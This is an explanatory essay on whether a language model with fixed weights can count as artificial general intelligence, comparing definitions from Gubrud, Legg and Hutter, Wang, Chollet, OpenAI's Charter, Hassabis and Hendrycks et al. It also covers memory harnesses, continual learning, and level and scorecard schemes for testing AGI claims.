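# Has AGI arrived if the model no longer learns? Definitions of artificial general intelligence and claims that a fixed-weight system meets them

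## What is claimed when a fixed-weight model is called AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, rather than limited to a single task such as playing chess. Researchers and companies have never agreed on an exact definition, and they differ over how broad, capable and independent the system has to be. Since 2023, some company heads, academics and commentators have said that AGI exists. They point to large language models, programs that produce text, computer code and commands to other software by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a sequence.

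On 3 September 2026, the American company OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that Astra might be the model that marked its arrival, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Language models do not normally learn as they work, the way a new employee does. The developer finishes training the model and then serves the same version to every user. Axios's account of the launch mentions no departure from this practice, so Brockman was most likely claiming that something that has stopped changing is generally intelligent. How odd that claim is depends on what exactly he was calling generally intelligent.

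### How training sets the weights, and why use leaves them alone

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that calculates with them. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) illustrates training with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." At first the model's guesses are close to random. The training software compares each guess with the word that actually came next, then adjusts each weight slightly to make that word more probable. After enough text, the weights hold a great deal of grammar, fact and method in compressed form. Developers then train the model further on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) that this later training changes the same weights, and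 that it is a misconception to see it as a filter on top of them. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights.

Answering a question is a different procedure from training. The software splits the request into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses its weights and those tokens to compute a probability for every possible next token. A selection rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. The weights are used like coefficients in a formula, and no step changes them. Changing them would require training, which the developer does not run while the model is serving customers.

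If *W* is the model's weights and *C* is everything it is given as input, its answer is a function *f*(*W*, *C*), apart from chance in the selection of tokens. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, observes that if the random-number seed and the numerical operations are also fixed, the whole run can come out only one way. So if *W* is the same on Monday and Friday, any systematic difference in Friday's answer must come from *C*.

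Developers have practical reasons for freezing *W*. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build their own library of skills, cites the cost and complexity of continual updates. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, add that one set of weights serves millions of users with different histories and cannot distinguish between them. They also warn that changing a single fact in the weights, such as who leads a country, can disturb other abilities. A customer's correction written into the shared weights would also reach every other customer, even if it was wrong.

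This is a convention, and researchers are working on ways around it. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), posted in November 2026 by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and nine co-authors, describes a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of its own. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen maths problems. But every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication. A month earlier, Google Research had described a "sleep" phase in which a model stops taking input and moves what it picked up in use into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* (2026) treats this as a design that may or may not reach products. Both projects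 are still research into weight-level learning, meaning learning that alters the weights themselves.

### A correction on Monday and a question on Friday

Suppose a bookkeeper asks an assistant on Monday to draft an invoice. The draft uses last year's sales-tax rate because the rate changed after the developer finished collecting training data. The bookkeeper types in the new rate, and the assistant corrects the invoice. On Friday the bookkeeper asks for another invoice.

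Monday's correction is in the context window, the limited amount of text and other input that a model can take into account at one time, so the invoices come out right for the rest of that conversation. Improving at a task from examples or feedback in the context window, with no change to the weights, is called in-context learning. The improvement lasts as long as the text stays in the window. If the bookkeeper opens a new conversation on Friday and nothing carries the correction over, *C* contains only the new request, and the model uses the old rate again. Zhou and colleagues describe new sessions as starting with "partial amnesia". *Prometheus Mind* (2026), which proposes a removable memory module for frozen models, gives the example of a user who gives their name in one conversation and has to give it again in the next.

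Many products carry information from one conversation to the next using external memory, meaning notes, files or databases that a system writes and later reads back into its context. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes both information drawn from past chats and saved memories, which the company stores separately from conversations and which users can inspect, correct and delete. If Monday's correction became a saved memory, the software can add it to the context window on Friday and the invoice comes out right, although *W* has not changed. If the bookkeeper deletes the memory and the chat it came from, the old rate returns.

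Storing information does not guarantee that a system will use it later. OpenAI says that ChatGPT does not keep every detail and does not search a user's history for every response. Zhou and colleagues write that when retrieval misses the right record, the system behaves as though it had never stored it.

The code that does the fetching and storing is part of the harness, the software around a model that feeds it input, runs its actions and manages its memory. In a coding agent, the harness may also run tests, cap the number of steps and stop to ask a person for approval.

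Continual learning means gaining new knowledge and skills over a long period of use while keeping the old ones. For a bookkeeper's AI assistant, that might mean learning from a year of corrections about tax rates, awkward clients and better ways of reconciling accounts, without getting worse at drafting contracts. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the classical version of the problem, in which a model meets a sequence of tasks and mostly loses access to the data from earlier ones. It has to do well on the current task while keeping its total error over all the tasks so far low. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material changes weights that the old abilities relied on, and those abilities collapse.

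That classical work assumed that learning happens in a training stage before release and that its results are stored in the weights. Hou and colleagues drop both assumptions and count memory stores and skill libraries as places where learning can accumulate. An assistant that keeps good notes could therefore count as a continual learner under their usage, but not under the classical one, however well it performs.

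### The model, the system around it, and the company behind it

"It does not learn" is a statement about some object, and people arguing over AGI have at least three in mind.

If "it" means only the weights and the code that runs them, the statement is true in the sense most people intend. Nothing that happens on Monday changes the model that runs on Friday. Lin makes the same point about "stateless", which he takes to mean only that the weights stay fixed during use. In-context learning happens within a conversation, but the model retains none of it.

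The statement that "it" no longer learns is open to dispute if "it" means the model together with its harness and memory, because such a system can do what people ordinarily call learning from experience. *Memento-Skills* describes an agent that retrieves a stored skill, carries it out through the frozen model, and uses the feedback to revise the skill, which changes the agent's later behaviour. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports on a similar frozen-weights agent that stored verdicts and corrections from its own work. With Mistral Large, the agent's success rate on single attempts was 2.6 times that of a baseline that looked things up in a static collection of documents. The agent also solved 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks.

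A sceptic can accept those numbers and still object that the model has learned nothing and has only been given better notes. Sunehag's notion of a system boundary, a decision about which parts belong to the system under study, explains the disagreement. Friday's note about the tax rate is outside help if the system is the model alone, but a product of the system's own earlier work if the system is the whole workflow. Either choice is legitimate if the boundary stays the same throughout a comparison, but in arguments about AGI it tends to shift. An enthusiast can include the memory when quoting a score and then credit the result to "the model", while a sceptic can leave out the same memory when saying that nothing was learned.

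"It" can also mean the developer's whole pipeline, which gathers data, retrains the model and releases new versions. In that sense the statement looks false. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out, though it excludes business customers by default. If the bookkeeper has a personal account and has not opted out, Monday's correction may help put the new tax rate into the weights of a later model, for every user.

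Something a user does on Monday will probably not affect a model's weights by Friday. Sullivan (2026), in *لماذا تتوالى إصدارات نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي؟* ("Why do AI model releases keep coming?"), counted eight flagship models from Anthropic and six from OpenAI between January and late September 2026, and noted that many recent releases repackage an earlier flagship. Some models are updated much more often. Cursor, which makes a code editor, releases new versions of its autocomplete model throughout the day, trained on which suggestions users accept or reject. For its coding model Composer, Cursor describes a new checkpoint, or saved set of weights, every five hours. At that pace, something a user did on Monday could well affect the weights in use on Friday, even though each checkpoint is fixed while in use.

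Moving the claim from the model to the pipeline brings in the engineers who choose the data, judge the results and decide what to release. Those engineers are already generally intelligent, so calling the pipeline AGI reveals little about the machine unless one can separate their share of the work from the machine's.

### What a claim needs before anyone can check it

A checkable claim that AGI has arrived has four parts: a named system, a definition, a threshold and evidence.

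A claim that a system is AGI needs to specify its configuration as well as its product name, because test scores can depend on the configuration. Lin argues that evaluators should assess the deployed configuration, including its tools, memory and settings. His example is GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Astra's score also varied with its configuration. On a test made of unfamiliar games, it scored 62.7% under the standard harness and 99.9% under one that let it retain its reasoning between moves, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* (2026).

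The abilities a system needs to count as AGI depend on the definition. OpenAI's Charter, a public statement of the company's principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while Sunehag defines it as the ability to perform all economically valuable human cognitive work. Both definitions concern what a system can do. Whether it is conscious is a separate question, and Lin's view is that current models are not. Neither definition mentions learning, so learning matters under them only if some of the work cannot be done without it.

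The threshold is the level of ability, under a stated definition, at which a system counts as AGI. A system that could do four-fifths of all valuable cognitive work would fall short of Sunehag's "all" but might satisfy the Charter's "most". "Most" also needs to be specified, since it could mean a majority of occupations, of working hours or of wages. The evidence has to come from the named configuration and bear on the abilities in the definition, since a high score in mathematics, for example, is weak evidence of ability in bookkeeping.

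Brockman's statement lacks several of these parts. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), he said the AGI era might have come with Astra, the model before it or the one after, so he did not specify which system he meant. Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) quotes him calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept", and concludes that the term now serves as marketing. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared the same week that AGI had arrived, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Huang and Brockman may still be right, but anyone who wants to test their claims has to supply the missing parts first, and the verdict may depend on which ones they pick.

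## What do the main definitions of AGI ask for?

The earliest known definition of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*. The paper argues that self-replicating factories, or an arms industry run entirely by AI, would make a military stand-off between equals unstable. Gubrud described AI systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge". They could do almost any industrial or military task that would otherwise need a human mind, such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle. They did not have to be conscious or have any ability that their job did not require.

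Gubrud applied the word "acquire" to the finished system, so on the natural reading, a machine that gained all its knowledge before release and could learn no more would not meet his definition. But he also expected people to copy such machines "without a 20-year educational process", much as developers now copy trained models. The two passages are consistent if every copy starts out educated and keeps learning, though Gubrud proposed no test for either.

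The phrase did not catch on at the time. Two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, brought it back into use around 2002, and by 2008 there was a book and a conference on the subject. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, writes in *A General Theory of Intelligence* that one reason for the new name was that historical accident had fixed what most people meant by "AI", so he and some others wanted another term for what they thought "AI" should mean. They did not all agree on that meaning. Goertzel defined it by results, as "Achieving complex goals in complex environments". The entrepreneur Peter Voss wanted a system that "can improve its own cognitive ability through self-directed learning", according to *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007).

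Legg and Hutter (2007) illustrate this disagreement in *Universal Intelligence* by asking whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly, but the adult can do far more. A fixed-weight system is an extreme case of the same question, because it stores more knowledge than any adult but its weights do not change after release.

### A score over every computable environment

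Legg and his co-author Marcus Hutter answered with a formula. They collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and reduced them to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Then they turned each part of the sentence into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the agent has to work out from the rewards what the goal is. Its intelligence is

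Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally it is a rule that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that takes the same history and gives the next observation and reward.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so V lies between 0 and 1.
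- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets in the total. Each extra bit of description halves it, so simple environments count for most.
- Σ means that one adds up the results over every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, and Υ (upsilon) is the sum.

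As a toy example, suppose there are only three environments. In the first, "Left pays", the agent presses one of two levers each round. The left lever earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, which adds up to 1. The right lever earns nothing. "Right pays" is the same game with the levers swapped. The third environment is chess, with a reward of 1 for winning. If the shortest programs for them take 3, 3 and 10 bits (the real figure for chess would be much larger), the weights are 1/8, 1/8 and 1/1,024.

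| Agent | Left pays | Right pays | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chess player that can do nothing else | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Presses left, then switches if left did not pay | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.188 |

The chess player comes last despite playing perfectly, and Legg and Hutter judge Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, the same way. The agent that switches comes first because its second press depends on what happened after its first. An agent that ignores its rewards gets exactly 0.125 from the two lever games together, whatever sequence it presses, because every round rewards left in one game and right in the other. Switching later lowers the score, so an agent that needs three unrewarded rounds before it switches gets only 1/8 in "Right pays" and 0.141 in total.

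So a high Υ requires learning during use, but nothing inside the winning agent changes. "Press left, and switch if left gave no reward" is the same rule in the first round as in the hundredth, and only the history it uses changes. A language model with fixed weights can be a π in this sense, with the weights as the rule and the context as the history. Legg and Hutter write that their definition "places no limits on the internal workings of the agent". Even AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, is a fixed rule applied to a growing history.

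π receives the entire history, whereas a real language model's context window holds only part of it. Legg and Hutter illustrate the limits of a short memory with a game that rewards the agent for alternating between up and down. An agent that keeps statistics only on its current observation and action cannot learn to alternate, while one that also tracks the previous step can. A fixed-weight model is similarly limited when its context window has lost the relevant events, unless its harness puts them back.

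Υ is a continuous scale with AIXI at the top and no threshold for AGI. Anyone who wanted to call a system AGI on this definition would have to choose a cut-off, and could not use the human score, because nobody knows what it is. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very well compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

The usual objection to Υ is that it can't be calculated, because no program can compute K in general, so the formula cannot serve directly as a test. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test, as the case of randomness shows. Mathematicians define a random infinite sequence as one with no regularity, even though no finite set of checks can rule out every regularity. If they had defined randomness as passing a particular set of checks, anyone could build a patterned sequence that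 passed. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to define intelligence cleanly and keep improving the tests. As a practical test, they suggest running an agent on a large random sample of environments, with K replaced by a computable measure that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011) developed a prototype in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

That reply seems an adequate answer to the objection about uncomputability, but it does less to justify the weights. K depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and a language that described chess in 2 bits would raise the chess player's score from 0.001 to 0.25, above everything else in the table. Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of language should matter little for highly capable agents, but they concede that it can change which of two agents scores higher and that nobody has found an elegant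 solution. The formula favours simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, without which these particular weights have little support.

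### Adaptation when knowledge and resources run short

Wang's definition has no formula and focuses much more on how a system works. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains what "insufficient" means. The system is finite, so it lacks the space to store everything and the time to process it. It is also open, meaning that nobody specified the content of its tasks before building it, and it works in real time. To adapt, it has to summarise its past experience to predict what comes next, and divide its limited resources among unlimited demands.

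An assistant doing a year of bookkeeping is in roughly this position. It encounters tax rules that did not exist when its developer trained it, has deadlines, and cannot reread every old invoice before answering each question. Wang would judge its intelligence by whether it makes the most of what it has. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that adaptation in this sense refers more to effort than to outcome and does not guarantee success.

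Wang's definition requires learning more directly than any of the others. Under it, a system that does not use its experience is not adapting and so is not intelligent, however much it knows. A bare language model adapts only within a single conversation. But the definition refers to a "system", and a model combined with a harness that stores corrections, revises them and selects which ones to retrieve is at least a candidate under that wording.

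Wang holds that a good working definition should be simple, close to common usage and fruitful for research, and should draw a sharp boundary. Wang's definition separates systems that adapt under these constraints from systems that do not, but sets no level that a system has to reach. *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2022) adds that two things can be comparable without being measurable. One system may be more intelligent than another even though intelligence has no natural unit, and for some pairs there may be no answer as to which is more intelligent. If so, "human-level" may not refer to a definite point.

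Legg and Hutter object that the mention of limited resources is either superfluous or wrong. If every real system has limits, the definition need not mention them. If someone invented a vastly more powerful computer that removed those limits, it would be strange to deny that the machine was intelligent for that reason. They add that a rat with human-level learning and problem-solving would not count as more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. A defender of Wang can answer that the definition separates a system that has to work things out from one that already holds every answer, and doesn't rate a system as more intelligent for having a smaller brain. That separation doesn't matter to Legg and Hutter, who would call a gigantic table of stored answers intelligent if it performed well.

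Crosby and Shevlin (2020) make a milder criticism. They accept most of the definition but suggest that success at tasks should count for slightly more, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. One of Legg and Hutter's own examples supports Wang's view. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every "yes" has earned a note, so in the thirteenth round any sensible player says yes again, and the questioner shoots him. A less intelligent player who had not noticed the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter call "yes" the intelligent choice and the survival luck, so they too separate intelligence from success in a single case. Over many cases the two are harder to separate, because an observer has little besides results to go on. Crosby and Shevlin's amendment therefore looks right for anyone judging a system from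 the outside.

### How cheaply a system gains a new skill

A developer who can supply unlimited data, or build in unlimited knowledge, can get excellent performance at almost any chosen task from a system that hardly generalises. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, therefore defines a system's intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". Chollet adjusts this measure for priors (what is built into the system before it starts), experience (the practice or data it gets) and generalisation difficulty (how far the test situations differ from those it practised on). *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022) roughly expresses this as the speed at which a system acquires skills, divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure it needed to acquire them.

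Suppose two assistants learn to fill in a new tax form and both reach 95% accuracy, one after 10 worked examples and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but if they started with similar priors, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition, which treats skill as "merely the output of the process of intelligence". If the 10,000 examples included the forms used in the test, there was no generalisation difficulty, and the second assistant's score is no evidence of intelligence. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text before they are tested, so on this account a high exam score is weak evidence of intelligence.

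A system that cannot improve at anything new scores nothing under Chollet's definition, so it has to learn during the evaluation. The definition does not specify where the improvement must be stored. Chollet includes memory in what it covers and does not mention networks or weights. In his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of grid puzzles, the solver sees a few worked examples of a hidden rule and must produce the next grid. A fixed-weight system can in principle solve these by in-context learning. The definition also does not specify how long a skill must last, so an assistant that mastered the form on Monday and had lost it by Friday could still score well. It therefore requires less than continual learning does.

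Chollet sets no threshold either. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* reads his definition as describing "a scale of generality" rather than a property that a system either has or lacks. Chollet says that general AI should be measured against human intelligence and the comparison should start from similar priors.

Some critics doubt that intelligence is only a matter of efficiency. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on Chollet's proposal, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared language models' results on two versions of ARC and on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. They found that a model with a higher ARC score was not necessarily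 the one people preferred. The pattern also did not carry over to question answering, extracting information from text, or coding. They propose measuring generality instead of intelligence, meaning a model's expected performance over a range of tasks, together with how its success declines as the tasks get harder.

Chollet's position is consistent with this result. If experience can produce skill, a measure of learning efficiency should diverge from a measure of present usefulness, so the mismatch that Dhar and colleagues found is roughly what we would expect. The mismatch still matters to an employer, who may care less about how quickly an assistant learns to fill in a form than about whether it can do so. The alternative, expected performance, also has a weakness. It depends on which tasks are included and how often each appears, so somebody has to choose weights, as with Υ.

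### Most of the work that people are paid for

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI from an employer's point of view, as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition sets a threshold for results, so a system that already had the skills it needed and never learned another would qualify if it did the work that well without much supervision.

If 30% of valuable work depended on remembering weeks of experience with a client or a project, a system without that ability could do the other 70% and still meet a definition that requires most valuable work. It would fail Sunehag's definition, which requires "all", so the choice between "most" and "all" determines whether an inability to learn rules out AGI.

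Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" economically valuable work can depend on how the work is measured. Take a small economy with ten clerks who earn $30,000 each and four surgeons who earn $100,000 each. An AI system that outperforms the clerks but not the surgeons meets the definition if work is measured by the number of workers, since clerks are 71% of them, but not if it is measured by wages, since clerks earn only 43% of the total. "Outperform humans" could also mean outperforming the average clerk or the best one. When machines do a task cheaply, its price tends to fall, and it then makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work. A system could therefore keep improving while the remaining work became harder for it.

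OpenAI has not settled these points elsewhere. *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which leaves out both work and autonomy. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not define the term.

The Charter is a statement of purpose and seems meant to be applied with judgement. It commits OpenAI to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. It leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements", with a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. That is reasonable for a promise about future conduct, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a particular model is AGI. The definition could be made precise by fixing a year, listing the work, deciding how to weight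 it and naming the workers for comparison, whereas the uncomputability of Υ cannot be fixed. But different choices would give different thresholds, and the Charter offers no reason to prefer one of them.

### Matching a human mind

The remaining approach compares AI with a person rather than with a person's job. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI in interviews as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. He uses this standard because, he says, the human brain is the only proof so far that general intelligence is possible. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes AGI as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...".

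Hassabis's definition is much harder to meet than the other, though the two sound alike. "All the capabilities that humans have" includes the best that anyone has ever done in any field, while the other definition describes one well-educated adult who is competent in every area. Hassabis has suggested asking whether a system that knew only what physicists knew in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity, which almost no well-educated adult could do.

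Both standards include learning after release, because people do not stop learning when their education ends. A bookkeeper who hears about a new tax rate on Monday normally still knows it on Friday. Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly include long-term memory storage among the ten abilities they score. Retention counts under these standards, unlike under Chollet's definition. The human standard does not settle whether notes are an adequate substitute for memory. People keep ledgers and diaries without being considered less intelligent, but a bookkeeper who remembered nothing without a diary would seem badly impaired. A fixed-weight model with external memory is somewhere between those two cases.

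Legg and Hutter give several reasons not to use people as the standard for intelligence. Memory and arithmetic once looked like hallmarks of intelligence but turned out to be trivial for computers. Tests designed for people assume that the test-taker is not a collection of special-purpose programs. That is safe to assume about humans, but software might earn a respectable IQ score and be next to useless at anything else. A test built around human abilities may also miss abilities that humans lack.

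Chollet answers that intelligence always has a scope. No system is good at everything conceivable, so anyone measuring intelligence has to specify a range of tasks, and for general AI the human range is the sensible choice. Legg and Hutter's account seems better for describing intelligence in flies, robots and people alike. Their objection carries less weight for AGI, though, because comparison with people has been part of the idea since Gubrud's paper. Gubrud also saw that an exact match was unlikely, because a machine that reproduced human intelligence would not get tired and would have direct access to databases and fast calculation. He concluded that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability".

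### One system, several verdicts

In a technical report also titled *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang describes the existing definitions as "not equivalent and even incompatible". A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block illustrates how much they differ. Block imagined a machine that passes for a person in conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table. If the table were extended to cover every possible history in every kind of task, the machine would be the purest case of a system that never changes.

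Legg and Hutter say this machine is extremely intelligent. It also learns, in their sense, because its entry for "left brought no reward" is "press right". It scores close to zero on Chollet's measure, since all of its skill came from priors. It is not intelligent by Wang's definition, because it is never short of knowledge and has nothing to adapt to. It is AGI by the Charter's definition if it can do the work unsupervised. Nobody could build such a table, and language models are not tables of this kind, but the same disagreement applies to them. Someone who thinks that only performance matters will not mind that a model's weights are fixed, while someone who thinks that intelligence is the process of gaining new abilities will want to see the model gain them.

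None of these definitions requires learning to change the weights. Gubrud, Wang, Chollet and OpenAI write about "systems", and Legg and Hutter about an "agent". *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) comes closest to setting a requirement for a system's internals. It defines intelligence as a capacity to "acquire, compress, and deploy useful internal structure" with limited energy, time and memory, but allows that structure to be explicit or implicit, learned or evolved, and held in one place or spread across a collective. Anyone who concludes from one of these definitions that a fixed-weight system cannot be AGI must also assume that context and stored notes cannot supply the learning the definition requires.

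| Definition | What it measures | Threshold | Learning after release | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud (1997) | Ability to replace human minds in industry and war | Rivals or surpasses the brain | Yes, if "acquire" describes the finished system | No test |
| Legg and Hutter | Expected reward over all computable environments | None | Needed for a high score | Uncomputable, and the weights depend on the choice of language |
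| Wang | Adaptation with too little knowledge and resources | A boundary, but no level | Yes | Success counts for too little |
| Chollet | Efficiency at gaining new skills | None, with humans as the benchmark | Yes, but it need not last | Weak guide to usefulness |
| OpenAI Charter | Performance at paid work | Better than humans at "most" of it | Only if the work needs it | "Most" is undefined |
| Hassabis | Range of human cognitive abilities | All of them | Yes, because people learn | Human yardstick |
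| Hendrycks and colleagues | Versatility and proficiency | A well-educated adult | Yes, through long-term memory | Human yardstick |

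## How do levels and scorecards turn a definition into a test?

To test a system against a phrase like "a well-educated adult", researchers must first choose the tasks, the people to compare it with, the pass mark, and a way to combine good results with bad ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind made some of those choices in 2023, when they proposed a scale of levels. In 2025 a larger group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety made all of them and expressed the result as a percentage. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for long-term memory storage. How far a system is from AGI on this kind of test depends heavily on how much weight the test gives that zero.

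### Levels of performance and generality

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, rate systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it does that well. Generality is rated as either narrow or general, and "general" means a wide range of non-physical tasks that includes learning new skills.

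| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Early rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
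| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, which for English writing means adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks. Morris and colleagues judged the chatbots of September 2023 to be Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so rated them Emerging AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that systems of about 2024 were still Emerging AGI under this scheme.

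A Competent AGI has to match the median practitioner at most cognitive tasks, which probably no human could do. The median bookkeeper, for example, is far worse at translation, programming or tax law than the median professional in each field. Morris and colleagues think the Competent level best fits many earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. They place OpenAI's Charter definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso.

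One of Morris and colleagues' principles is that a definition should concern a system's capabilities, not the processes behind them. A system therefore doesn't have to be conscious or understand things as humans do. By the same reasoning, fixed weights can't disqualify a system, because where it stores what it has learned is a matter of process. But Morris and colleagues also require "metacognitive" abilities, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, on the grounds that nobody can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. A fixed-weight system would have to show that it can learn new skills, which it could do through its context window or stored notes. Like Chollet, they don't say how long a new skill has to last, so a test designer would have to decide.

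It is also unclear whether a system could fail at learning and still keep its level. Morris and colleagues call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality, but they base the rating on "most" tasks and leave open whether any task is mandatory. Failing at learning would barely matter if learning is one task among hundreds, but it would rule a system out of every general level if learning is mandatory. For a fixed-weight system, whether learning is mandatory could matter more than the percentile.

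Morris and colleagues deliberately propose no benchmark. They expect that a system would have to pass a very high share of a benchmark's tasks but probably not all of them, because people's abilities are uneven too and people still count as generally intelligent. Testers would keep adding new tasks. To show that a system is not AGI at a given level, they would only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

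Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that generality is a matter of degree, and they propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify such systems, presents their scheme beside the grid. The objection seems right, because a system that handles text, code and mathematics but not images is neither narrow nor fully general, and the grid has no category for it.

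### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a scorecard with a list of tasks, which the levels lack. Its 33 authors include Gary Marcus and the psychometrician Kevin McGrew, who has written extensively on the theory of human abilities behind the test.

That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It grew out of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. If people who do well on one vocabulary test also tend to do well on others, the tests probably draw on a shared ability. CHC theory arranges abilities in three layers. Narrow abilities, such as remembering a string of digits, belong to broad ones, such as working memory. A general factor is at the top, because people who are good in one broad area tend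 to be better than average in the others. Almost all major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow this scheme, at least implicitly.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into a list of ten, each worth up to 10 points, and divided those points among narrower tasks. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
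|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve algebra and calculus problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film of up to three hours | 2 | 4 |
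| Long-term memory storage | Recall a novel's ending from yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

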